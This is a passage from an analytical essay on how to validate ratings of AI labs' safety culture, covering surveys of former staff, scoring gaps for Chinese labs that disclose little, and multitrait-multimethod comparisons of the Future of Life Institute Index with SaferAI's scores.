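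Sampling error widens this range by roughly 12 points at each end, but it is still much more useful than the original one. In this example, it would also show that the first 30 respondents were too gloomy.

### Designing the survey

The survey should start from a list of everyone who left during a fixed period, such as July 2024 to June 2026, with each person's team and departure date. Professional profiles and research papers' author lists will supply many of the names. The people who listed former OpenAI staff took some of their data from a public database and still called their list incomplete, so asking the lab for at least the total number of leavers would help.

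The researcher then samples from each team and, as far as possible, from each reason for leaving, and weights the answers by the size of each group. Suppose that six of 200 leavers are public critics who rate the lab 1.5 out of 5, while the others would average 3.4. Critics are easy to find and willing to talk, so all six might end up among 24 respondents. The plain average would then be 2.9. Weighting the critics at 3%, their share of all leavers, raises it to 3.3. The researcher may learn why some people left only by asking them, and can adjust the weights afterwards.

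Researchers should pay all former employees the same amount whatever they report, and invite them in neutral terms, because an appeal to help others may make people harsher. KSAT reports that New York's council is considering a bill that would give whistleblowers part of the fines from AI companies that break the law. This might well expose wrongdoing, but it rewards only negative reports, so researchers shouldn't recruit respondents this way.

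The order of the questions matters too:

| Order | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In which months did you work on a product launch or its safety tests? | Sets the period the person can describe |
| 2 | When did you last see someone question a test result? | Finds a particular event |
| 3 | Who replied, what did they say, and did the launch date move? | Records how the lab responded |
| 4 | What happened to that person over the next three months? | Looks for punishment or reward |
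| 5 | Can you describe a time when the lab handled a concern differently? | Guards against picking one extreme case |
| 6 | Overall, was it safe to raise concerns? | Gives an opinion to compare with the staff survey |

Questions about general opinions come last because a person who has just called a lab reckless may search for memories that support that judgment. Dates also make answers easier to corroborate. If two former employees separately recall that a launch slipped by a week in March, their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had both called the culture bad.

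Respondents shouldn't have to reveal technical secrets, and they should have access to an independent lawyer. They should be able to skip any question without giving a reason, so that someone under a secret agreement doesn't have to disclose that it exists. An outside organization can confirm that respondents worked at the lab, then replace their names with codes. The published results shouldn't report any group smaller than about five people, or describe anyone as specifically as "a pretraining researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026".

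Current staff should answer the same questions about the same months. If former and current staff agree that a launch moved but disagree about whether the lab is a safe place to object, they are judging the same events differently. If they disagree about whether it moved, someone has misremembered or is afraid to say. Current employees' public remarks can add a little evidence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company has no plan yet. This is a bad sign for Anthropic's preparations but a modestly good one for its culture, since a senior employee felt able to write it under his own name, though a junior engineer might not.

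### When one resignation counts twice

Because the Index counts departures over safety as evidence, a well-publicized resignation can lower a lab's grade. A researcher who then looks for former employees will find the person who resigned first. That person's low rating matches the low grade, but the same resignation has affected both, so the match only looks like confirmation from an independent insider.

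Low ratings from people whose resignations already appear in OpenAI's Index entry would therefore add little support to the company's grade. The Index also has a personal link to the Right to Warn letter, which Stuart Russell, one of the Index's seven reviewers, endorsed.

Dates can rule out some of this overlap. Coxon resigned three months after the institute stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition, so his departure can't have influenced Anthropic's B for governance. It could influence the next edition. Other former employees may also describe their old employer differently after reading his thread, so the researcher should record when each person answered.

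The safest check uses only former employees who left quietly, and reports public critics' ratings separately. This excludes some of the best-informed witnesses, who should still contribute to a full assessment of the lab. But if those who left quietly also rate the lab poorly, and describe events that never reached the press, the low grade has support beyond the resignation that helped produce it.

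## Comparing Chinese and Western labs that disclose unequally

Public testimony about safety culture comes mostly from people who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For DeepSeek and Z.ai, the reviewers of the Summer 2026 Index had no whistleblowing cases, leaks or whistleblowing policies to read, and both labs got an F for governance.

An F like this can mean that a lab handles safety badly, that it has sensible safety practices but doesn't publish them, or that it tells a regulator what an American lab would put in a system card. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. A researcher checking a measure of safety culture still has to try to separate the two, because only poor practice is evidence of poor culture.

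### What Chinese labs must tell the state

The institute's guide to Chinese regulation describes national rules that require labs to file their algorithms with the authorities, assess a model's security before release, label AI-generated content and keep records of where their training data came from. A lab that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and the loss of its license. Technical standards are voluntary, but regulators refer to them when judging whether a lab has complied with the law, so most labs treat them as compulsory.

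China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI also require labs to report some failures. A lab that finds unlawful content must remove it, adjust the model if necessary and notify the authorities. The institute's guide mentions no duty to publish that report. A Chinese lab could therefore report a lot to the regulator and still have a nearly empty entry in the Index.

Much of that file would not be about catastrophic risk, though. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) finds that the standards China's internet regulator released in March 2025 in the name of AI safety encode the Communist Party's system of information control. According to the institute, no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, but *AI Safety in China #23* explains that it creates no new binding obligations for developers.

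Whether regulation could explain a blank entry therefore depends on the topic:

| Topic | Duty under Chinese rules | What a blank entry could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment before release | Binding | The lab probably did one and didn't publish it |
| Reporting of incidents | Binding for unlawful content | The lab may report these, but perhaps not other dangers |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Only drafts and guidance at national level | The lab may test privately or not at all |
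| Protection of whistleblowers | None, according to the institute | The lab may have an unpublished policy or none |

A researcher can't assume that a regulator oversees whistleblowing, the topic closest to safety culture. Even where a regulator is involved, its checks may be weak. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority lack the specialized capacity to evaluate frontier models.

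### The whistleblowing scores with the blanks left blank

The institute rates whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, such as whether a policy covers contractors and whether staff can report anonymously. It also gives a 0 when it finds no information, so a 0 can mean either that a policy lacks a protection or that outsiders don't know whether it has one.

The items fall into five sections, and a lab's score is the average of its five section averages. For Anthropic, this gives

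$$L = \frac{8.25 + 7 + 3 + 0 + 10}{5} = 5.65,$$

which the institute rounds to 5.7. To treat every 0 as unknown, a researcher can keep $L$ as the lowest possible score and find the highest by replacing each 0 with a 10. If the items with a 0 carry a share $m$ of the total weight, the highest possible score is

$$U = L + 10m.$$

The items on which Anthropic scored 0 make up about 40% of the weight, so its score could be anywhere from 5.7 to 9.7. DeepSeek scored 0 on every item, so $m = 1$ and its score could be anywhere on the scale.

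| Lab | Published score | Items above 0 | Range if every 0 is unknown | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 18 | 5.7–9.7 | Published policy |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 20 | 5.4–8.8 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 20 | 5.8–9.0 | Survey answers |
| Meta | 4.7 | 16 | 4.7–9.4 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | 8 | 1.2–8.8 | Answers to the previous survey |
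| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5–8.8 | Its parent company's code of ethics |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1–9.6 | A short statement on its website |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0–10 | None |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0–10 | None |

(For Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral, the item scores don't reproduce the published averages, so these ranges start from the recalculated ones.)

Every range includes all the scores from 6 to 8.5. If every 0 is unknown, the scores can't rank a single pair of labs.

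This is too generous to labs whose policies anyone can read. Anthropic's zeros for acknowledging reports and giving feedback on time probably describe its published policy fairly, but they may not match what it does, because a California law that the institute summarizes in the same chapter requires monthly updates on certain safety reports. American labs, too, can have practices that the law requires but their policies don't mention.

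A score of 10 for DeepSeek is also implausible. A policy that combined the best score any lab received on each item would get only 7.8. Using that as the maximum narrows DeepSeek's range to 0–7.8, which still overlaps with every other lab's. A researcher could go further and assume that DeepSeek is no better than the best lab in the table, but the ranking would then depend on that assumption.

Labs can avoid a low score without publishing anything. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, yet it scored 5.6 because it described its arrangements in the survey. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the questions about whistleblowing.

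Mistral is the most useful comparison because it is a Western lab that neither published its whistleblower policy nor answered the survey. It says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but its published score is the same as Alibaba Cloud's. The institute based its items partly on the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive, and as a French company Mistral is presumably bound by national rules that implement it. Yet it scored 0 on 27 of the 29 items. Staying silent leads to scores this low whatever a lab's nationality, though nationality may help explain why all three Chinese labs are silent.

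A lab with a good whistleblowing policy has every reason to publish it, so it is reasonable to treat silence as a bad sign. This argument is strongest where publishing earns a lab some credit. American labs face questions about whistleblowing from reporters, legislators and their own staff. If a Chinese lab's customers and regulators never ask, it has less reason to publish a good policy, so its silence is weaker evidence of a bad one. The institute also already penalizes silence in a separate transparency indicator, so scoring an unseen policy as 0 for quality counts the same fact twice.

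### When nobody has reported anything

The Index has the same entry on reporting culture for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral: "No public or media record of reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents", and none of disputes over non-disclosure agreements or of leaks. The absence of leaks could mean that a lab resolves problems internally, as the institute's note on best practice describes. It could also mean that employees are afraid to talk or that reporters can't publish what they hear.

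How much the silence reveals depends on how often incidents become public. Suppose that over two years, a lab with a bad culture has an 80% chance of an incident worth reporting, and a lab with a good culture has a 20% chance. In a country where 70% of such incidents become public, the chance of a clean public record is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.44$ for the bad lab and $1 - 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.86$ for the good one. A researcher who thought good and bad equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of a good culture at

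$$\frac{0.86}{0.86 + 0.44} \approx 66\%.$$

If only 10% of incidents become public, the same clean record gives

$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.92} \approx 52\%,$$

which is hardly better than a coin toss. The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two countries is realistic. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes government censorship of both traditional media and online platforms. Employment conditions matter too, since people talk less freely if they would struggle to find another job.

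Incidents at Chinese companies sometimes become public. An Alibaba employee's 2021 accusation of sexual assault reached a huge audience through the company's intranet and Chinese social media. Alibaba dismissed her, along with ten colleagues who had publicized the case internally, which may have discouraged other employees from speaking up.

Alibaba Cloud got a D- for governance despite this case, while DeepSeek and Z.ai each got an F with no such case on record. The reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for its code of ethics. The grades don't show that Alibaba's employees are safer when they speak up than employees at the other two companies.

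A researcher could estimate the share of incidents that become public by asking labor lawyers and journalists in Beijing, Hangzhou and Paris how many retaliation cases at technology companies they have heard of and how many of those the press reported. The estimates would be rough, but better than assuming the same share everywhere.

### How well the institute's remedies work

The institute has tried to correct this problem. It gives reviewers its guide to Chinese regulation, with a summary for each domain, so that they don't judge Chinese labs only by American and European habits of voluntary disclosure. The panel also includes Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

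The guide includes the fair point that Chinese labs may publish few voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect other things of them, but it has no instructions for turning this into a grade. One reviewer might give a lab credit for obeying a binding rule, while another gives credit only for what the lab does beyond the law. The institute favors the second view in its recommendations. It says that the Chinese labs' ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership", and it describes complete deference to government guidance as passivity.

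The guide helps least with governance, which it summarizes in a single sentence: China has no framework for protecting whistleblowers. Reviewers can learn from this that the law doesn't fill the gap, but not what the labs do. Parts of the guide are also out of date. It relies on version 2.0 of a national AI safety governance framework, but headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* show that version 3.0 had appeared by late September 2026.

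A reviewer in Beijing can read Chinese sources and may know how the labs deal with regulators. But the institute doesn't disclose whether Zeng graded governance. Even if he did, his grade would be one of several in the average, and knowing the country doesn't replace evidence about a particular lab.

The institute could test the guide by asking reviewers to grade the Chinese labs before and after reading it. If the grades don't change, the guide isn't correcting anything. If they rise, the reviewers' written reasons would show whether they had learned about the labs' real practices or were only allowing for difficult circumstances. Increases that only allow for circumstances shouldn't be included in a criterion for checking safety culture measures.

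### Evidence from China

Chinese sources can fill some of the blanks, but few of them deal directly with culture.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, is the obvious place to start. In July it published the 2026 edition of its report on the state of AI safety in China, and it runs a platform that evaluates the risks of frontier models. The 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier safety a month. Research like this shows that people in China study the risks, but it doesn't show how a lab's managers react to bad news.

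Industry commitments come closer to showing how labs handle safety. Chinese companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they reaffirmed these commitments in 2025 under CnAISDA, a new Chinese association for AI safety and development, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks CnAISDA has raised the standing of experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but these experts' views don't show how member companies handle safety internally.

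AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and called compliance elsewhere patchy. By June 2026, neither Z.ai nor Mistral had published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework it wrote with Concordia AI, along with the results of tests for frontier risks. The lab isn't one of the nine in the Index, but its example weakens the excuse that conditions in China prevent labs from publishing such things. Concordia AI would have a conflict of interest if it ever rated that framework, much like SaferAI's with G42.

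Outsiders can learn some things without a lab's help. At least seven Chinese developers release capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks these models pose to American security. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore test the models' safeguards. CAICT, a research institute under a Chinese ministry, also runs safety assessments. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies can register their models, receive certificates and have their results publicized. Registration is voluntary, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that a company failed, and neither does a missing policy.

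The newsletters are most useful for finding events to ask about in interviews. Concordia AI mentioned a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance in its headlines from September and October 2026. Both came after the Index's June cutoff. An interviewer could ask Z.ai's engineers whether anyone objected to the staged release, who wanted it and who made the decision.

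### Do the questions mean the same thing?

A confidential survey could avoid the disclosure problem, since engineers at DeepSeek can describe things the company has never published. But researchers can compare answers across countries only if the survey has measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same experience of safety culture would give the same answers on average, whichever country they work in.

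Chinese and Western engineers will probably interpret the word "safety" differently. Its Chinese equivalent, *anquan*, also means "security", and Chinese standards apply it to political content. If the survey asks whether managers would delay a launch over a safety problem, an engineer in Hangzhou may truthfully answer yes because the law requires a security assessment, while an engineer in San Francisco may be thinking of a faulty cyberattack test. Engineers may also disagree about which dangers are serious. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a state-affiliated think tank that believes AI could escape human control but gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon. An engineer who agrees with the think tank could still work at a lab where managers welcome bad news.

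Describing the problem is safer, as in "Four days before a launch, an engineer finds that a test of the model's hacking ability was faulty. Nobody outside the company has asked about it. What would her manager do?"

The usual statistical test treats person $i$'s answer to question $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the person's view of the lab's culture and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the answer responds to that view, and the intercept $\tau_j$ is the answer that someone with an average view would give.

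The researcher first checks that the same questions group together in both languages, then that the loadings match, and finally that the intercepts match. Average scores are comparable only if all three checks succeed. For example, the loading might be 0.8 in both languages, but the intercept might be 3.5 in English and 3.1 in Chinese because the translation sounds harsher. Two labs with identical cultures would then score 0.4 points apart on a five-point scale. A researcher who ignored the intercepts would mistake this for a difference in culture of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations.

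Checking this reliably usually takes a couple of hundred answers in each language, so researchers will probably have to pool answers from several labs. If only a few questions fail, researchers can drop or rewrite them.

The test can find questions that behave differently from the others, but it cannot distinguish a real difference in culture from something else that shifts all the answers in proportion to their loadings. Fear that a manager will read the answers could cause such a shift. Anchoring vignettes would help detect different standards, but not fear. To isolate the effect of translation, researchers could recruit bilingual engineers at Western labs and randomly give them the Chinese or the English version. Any difference beyond chance between the two groups would come from the language, since the engineers work at the same labs.

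### Scoring and ranking the labs

The researcher should give every lab two scores, one for disclosure and one for practice:

1. For disclosure, record the share of items on which the lab has published or supplied evidence.
2. For practice, mark each item as good, partial, poor or unknown, and use "poor" only when there is evidence of poor practice.
3. Where a law requires the practice, note what it requires and look for evidence that the lab complies.
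4. Send the unknown items to the lab in its own language, and offer to keep the answers confidential.
5. Calculate the lowest and highest possible practice scores from whatever remains unknown.
6. Test the survey questions for measurement invariance before comparing averages.
7. Rank one lab above another only if its lowest possible score is higher than the other's highest.

Applying the last rule to the whistleblowing scores, a researcher might accept every 0 for the four labs that published a policy or described one in the latest survey, and treat the other five labs' zeros as unknown. The researcher could then rank only 6 of the 36 pairs of labs, the ones among those four. One of the six is doubtful, because Anthropic scores higher than Google DeepMind in the published averages but lower in the recalculated ones.

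Filling in missing scores with zeros would especially distort a check of a culture instrument. If the instrument also gives a 0 wherever its designers found nothing, it will agree with the Index about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral simply because both count missing evidence as 0.

Disclosure also needs to be scored again each year because it can change while practice stays the same. Fudan University notes in a commentary on the 2026 AI Index Report that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40. If labs everywhere are publishing less, the ranges will widen for Western labs too, and a ranking justified one year may not be justified the next.

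## Testing whether different ratings agree on the same trait

The Index and SaferAI both score labs on governance. After allowing for missing information, a researcher can check whether the two sets of scores agree, but agreement alone would be weak evidence. Raters who simply admire the same labs will agree about governance and everything else. A useful test has to check whether raters agree more closely when they judge the same trait than when they judge different ones.

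*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a way to test whether different ratings agree on the same trait. It proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

### The matrix and its rules

Every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it, which can be a questionnaire, a test or a particular rater. Method variance is the part of the differences between scores that comes from the method. One source of it is the halo effect. Campbell and Fiske mention a 1920 study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, and it is hard to believe that the two traits are really that closely related.

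They also describe a study of 166 people for whom the researcher had both peer ratings and objective measures of intelligence and effort. Peers' ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.46 with measured intelligence, but they correlated just as highly with measured effort. The two peer ratings correlated at 0.66 with each other, while the two objective measures correlated at only 0.10. The peers may have noticed something real about each person, but they didn't separate intelligence from effort very well, which the correlation between rated and measured intelligence alone would not have shown.

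Campbell and Fiske set four rules for reading the table:

1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should give scores that correlate clearly above zero.
2. This correlation should be higher than any between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

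The first rule tests convergent validity, meaning that different ways of measuring a trait give similar results. The others test discriminant validity, meaning that a measure distinguishes its trait from other traits. A measure can therefore fail by correlating too highly with a measure of something else. In one test of "social intelligence", the subtest on recognizing people's mental states was probably measuring verbal ability, because it correlated at 0.47 with an ordinary vocabulary test but at only 0.23 and 0.31 with two other subtests of social intelligence.

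The third rule is the hardest to satisfy. Most of the published data that Campbell and Fiske examined did not meet it, so it would not be unusual for a pair of lab scorecards to fail it too.

### Two traits, two scorecards and five labs

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the only labs in both the Summer 2026 Index and SaferAI's study. The two traits compared are governance and the rest of risk management. The Index grades governance under Governance and Accountability, and SaferAI scores it under risk governance. For the rest of risk management, the closest Index grade is Safety Frameworks, and the SaferAI score is the average of the other three dimensions in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The numbers in brackets are ranks.

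| Lab | Index: governance | Index: frameworks | SaferAI: governance | SaferAI: the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B (1) | B- (1) | 49% (1) | 29.3% (2) |
| OpenAI | C (2) | C+ (2) | 35% (2) | 32.7% (1) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (3) | C (3) | 12% (5) | 23.3% (3.5) |
| Meta | D+ (4) | C- (4) | 15% (4) | 23.3% (3.5) |
| xAI | F (5) | D (5) | 16% (3) | 16.0% (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. When there are no ties, it is

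$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of labs and $d$ is the difference between a lab's two ranks. For governance, the two scorecards give Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta the same ranks, while Google DeepMind and xAI are each two places apart:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6(0+0+4+0+4)}{5 \times 24} = 0.60.$$

Google DeepMind and Meta tie on SaferAI's other dimensions, so correlations with that column use the ordinary correlation formula on the ranks. The full matrix is below, with same-trait correlations in bold.

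| | Index: governance | Index: frameworks | SaferAI: governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Index: frameworks** | 1.00 | | |
| **SaferAI: governance** | **0.60** | 0.60 | |
| **SaferAI: the rest** | 0.87 | **0.87** | 0.56 |

A complete matrix would also include each score's reliability, which neither organization has published.

The governance ratings do poorly on the first rule. In 21 of the 120 possible orders, or 17.5% of the time, a random ranking of the five labs would match one scorecard at least as well as the other scorecard does. For the rest of risk management, the figure is about 3%.

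Governance clearly fails the second rule. The Index's governance grades correlate at 0.60 with SaferAI's governance scores, but at 0.87 with SaferAI's scores for everything else. The other trait also fails, but narrowly, because the correlation between the two sets of ratings for that trait is also 0.87, which equals one of the correlations it should exceed.

Both traits fail the third rule for the Index, whose two grades rank the five labs identically. Both pass it for SaferAI, though governance passes by only 0.04.

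The fourth rule needs at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation, which can't form a pattern. But that correlation differs between the methods, at 1.00 in the Index and 0.56 in SaferAI's study. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats a large difference like this as a sign that at least one method strongly affects the scores.

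### Why governance grades might track everything else

A reviewer's general impression of each lab would produce this result. A reviewer who considers a lab careful might give it good grades for both governance and its framework, and those grades would match any other list of careful labs. They would match SaferAI's governance scores less well if those scores depended on the content of particular framework clauses.

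This is more plausible because SaferAI gave governance to a separate first scorer, while an Index reviewer can grade both domains in one sitting. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which such a difference seemed to matter. When the same observers rated people's popularity and expansiveness (roughly, how much they liked others) as part of one task, the two ratings correlated at 0.84 in one setting and 0.73 in another. When fellow participants supplied the two scores through separate tasks, the correlation was 0.47.

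The traits' definitions could also explain some of the result. The Index's governance grade covers legal structure and whistleblowing, while SaferAI's covers decision-making, internal challenge, audits, board oversight, culture and transparency. The median company in SaferAI's study scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, which the Index's governance domain doesn't directly assess. Risk governance is also one of the four indicators in the Safety Frameworks grade, so that grade doesn't cleanly measure "the rest".

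SaferAI's culture criteria turn out to matter more than their small weight suggests. At 10% of its governance dimension, they contribute about 5.8 of xAI's 16 points, 1.2 of Google DeepMind's 12 and 0.3 of Meta's 15. Without culture, xAI would have about 10.2 points and Google DeepMind 10.8. The governance correlation between the scorecards would rise from 0.60 to 0.90. (SaferAI rounds its scores, so xAI could still be slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, in which case the correlation would be 0.70.)

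Much of the disagreement thus comes from culture, the trait a researcher wants to check. SaferAI's culture scores alone correlate at only 0.40 with the Index's governance grades. A researcher could get a higher correlation by dropping the culture criteria, but it would no longer have much to do with culture.

### How easily five labs change the answer

The difference between 0.60 and 0.87 depends on small differences in scores. SaferAI's governance scores for xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind are 16%, 15% and 12%. If xAI and Google DeepMind swapped scores, the governance correlation would rise from 0.60 to 1.00. If xAI and Meta swapped instead, each score would change by only one percentage point, and the correlation would be 0.70.

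If two rankings of five labs match perfectly and then two labs $k$ places apart swap in one of them, the correlation falls by $k^2/10$. With nine labs, it falls by $k^2/60$. Swapping labs two places apart therefore lowers the correlation by 0.40 with five labs but only 0.07 with nine.

The tie between Google DeepMind and Meta matters less. More precise scores would raise the 0.87 to 0.90 if they put Google DeepMind ahead and lower it to 0.80 if they put Meta ahead.

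Another quick check is to recompute the correlations with one lab left out. Without xAI, the Index's governance grades correlate at 0.80 with SaferAI's governance scores and at 0.74 with SaferAI's other scores, so the apparent sign of a general impression disappears. Without Google DeepMind, both correlations are 0.80.

Using scores instead of ranks also weakens the result. With letter grades converted to grade points, the governance correlation is 0.77 and the correlation between Index governance and SaferAI's other scores is 0.85. The second correlation is still higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.27 to about 0.09. These figures are approximate because letter grades don't show the exact domain averages.

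A researcher should therefore treat the general impression as only a possibility. A rough calculation that treats the two correlations as independent suggests that a study would need about 22 labs for a gap between 0.60 and 0.87 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Fewer than 22 labs appear in both ratings, and there may not be 22 frontier labs.

Adding more labs wouldn't fix the difference in dates between the scorecards. SaferAI scored a version of Anthropic's framework that the company had replaced before the Index's reviewers did their grading, so some of the disagreement could reflect a real change. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and those would be a better starting point for anyone repeating the calculation.

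Shared evidence is a more serious problem because it affects the two traits differently. SaferAI's material went into the Index's Safety Frameworks grades but not its governance grades, which probably raises the 0.87 for the rest of risk management. This also distorts comparisons between the scorecards' correlations, which a researcher could still have made if the overlap had raised them all equally. Campbell and Fiske call this relative validity, and they suspect that it is often the best anyone can hope for.

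Their largest example had a similar flaw. In that study, 124 clinical psychology students rated themselves, and three teammates rated each student. Assessment staff then rated the students after seeing those ratings. For assertiveness, staff and teammates agreed at 0.71, but teammates and the students themselves agreed at only 0.46. Campbell and Fiske list the staff's access to the other ratings as one possible reason for the difference. Staff and teammates also both judged the students from the outside, and both sets of ratings combined three judges. Campbell and Fiske put most weight on the comparison between teammates and students because those ratings were entirely separate. By the same reasoning, the 0.60 for governance is more trustworthy than the 0.87, although it supports the scorecards less strongly.

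### Adding a culture survey to the matrix

A staff survey would be the third method in the matrix, and it must measure at least two traits to be useful there. For example, staff could rate how managers respond to safety concerns and, separately, how thorough the lab's tests for dangerous capabilities are. Outside raters would judge the same two traits.

The table shows two invented sets of results.

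| Correlation | The survey measures culture | The survey measures a general impression |
|---|---|---|
| Survey culture with outside culture | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Survey culture with outside testing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Survey testing with outside culture | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Survey culture with survey testing | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The first row is the same in both columns, and most researchers would think to report only that row. The other three rows show whether the survey distinguishes culture from testing.

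The Index can't supply the outside ratings for this test. Its governance and frameworks grades put the five labs in the same order, so any survey, however good, must have the same rank correlation with both. Using all nine labs helps only a little, because the two grades then correlate at 0.90. A survey that correlated at 0.8 with governance would have to correlate at 0.46 or more with frameworks, so the 0.4 in the table would be impossible.

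A new expert panel would be a better source if it rated each trait separately, ideally with different panelists for each. SaferAI's criteria could serve as another method, but even a good survey's results might differ from them because they cover only promises.

Campbell and Fiske advise including traits that should be unrelated to each other. For labs, one candidate is pay. Staff could rate how well their lab pays, and outside recruiters could rate it too. If staff ratings of safety culture matched recruiters' ratings of pay as closely as they matched experts' ratings of culture, the survey might be measuring staff contentment. Passing this test would show that the survey can distinguish culture from pay, but some other trait might still be mixed in.

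If the survey and the outside ratings don't agree about culture at all, Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait well, only one of them measures it, or the trait isn't a single thing. For example, a lab where engineers happily criticize a test might still punish anyone who criticizes a launch date, and averaging its openness to the two kinds of criticism would give a score that describes neither. In that case the researcher should split the trait and test each part, which is more useful than discarding the survey.

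### What factor models add and how much data they need

Reading a matrix by eye is crude. Random error lowers correlations, so a trait can appear to fail simply because one of its scores is unreliable. Factor models try to separate the causes. The most natural one treats the score for trait $t$ by method $m$ as

$$x_{tm} = \lambda_{tm}T_t + \gamma_{tm}M_m + \varepsilon_{tm}$$

where $T_t$ is the trait and $M_m$ is the method's influence, each with its own loading, and $\varepsilon_{tm}$ is random error. With enough data, a researcher could estimate how much of a governance grade reflects governance and how much reflects the Index's general view of a lab.

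The example with two traits and two methods is too small for this model, however many labs it includes, because infinitely many solutions would fit. Four scores give ten known quantities (four variances and six covariances), but the model has 14 unknowns: eight loadings, four error variances, the correlation between the traits and the correlation between the methods.

With three traits and three methods, the model has 33 unknown quantities and 45 known ones to estimate them from, which is enough in principle. But the nine scores would come from at most nine labs, and a correlation matrix from nine labs has at most eight independent dimensions. With five labs, it has at most four. In either case, at least one score is an exact linear combination of the others, so the matrix has no inverse and the standard method of fitting the model, which needs one, can't be used.

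Larger samples don't guarantee success either. Marsh and colleagues report that, even with simulated data designed to suit it, this model often fails to reach a solution or gives impossible negative error variances. Simpler versions have these problems less often but require stronger assumptions, such as that the methods' influences are unrelated. Experts disagree about which version to use.

Marsh and colleagues propose returning to the 1959 rules, applying them to correlations that a simpler factor model has corrected for error, and testing each rule statistically. Their illustration uses 18,047 cases from an international study of mathematics and science students, with several questions for each trait. This approach makes sense for a survey of employees, but surveying 2,000 people at nine labs still provides only nine labs to compare with the Index.

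Comparing teams within a large lab is more promising. If a lab has 100 teams, a researcher could compare a staff survey with confidential interviews and with records of how long each team's safety reports wait for an answer. That could show whether the survey distinguishes speaking up from workload, but not whether it ranks Anthropic and OpenAI correctly, because a lab's overall culture affects all its teams.

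### Disagreement among ESG and hospital ratings

Researchers in other fields have compared ratings using far more cases. ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For governance alone, the average was 0.30, the lowest of the three dimensions.

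Credit ratings, by contrast, correlate at about 0.99. Berg and colleagues point out that creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined as the chance of default, and that companies report their finances under mature standards. Safety culture at AI labs has neither advantage, so the 0.60 correlation for governance is unsurprising.

The study is most useful for its explanation of why the agencies disagree. Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and traced the disagreement to three sources:

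| Source | What it means | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies judge the same attribute by different indicators, such as staff turnover or lawsuits for labor practices | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts an attribute, such as lobbying, that another ignores | 38% |
| Weight | Agencies differ on how important an attribute is | 6% |

The share of disagreement attributed to each source depends on how broadly one defines the categories. If two indicators had to be identical to count as measuring the same attribute, all the disagreement would be due to scope. Berg and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated the analysis with categories from an outside standards board, so their own sorting is less likely to explain the findings.

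They also found a halo effect. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others. After they controlled for company and category, the agency's overall view of the company explained 15% of the variation in category scores, a substantial but limited share.

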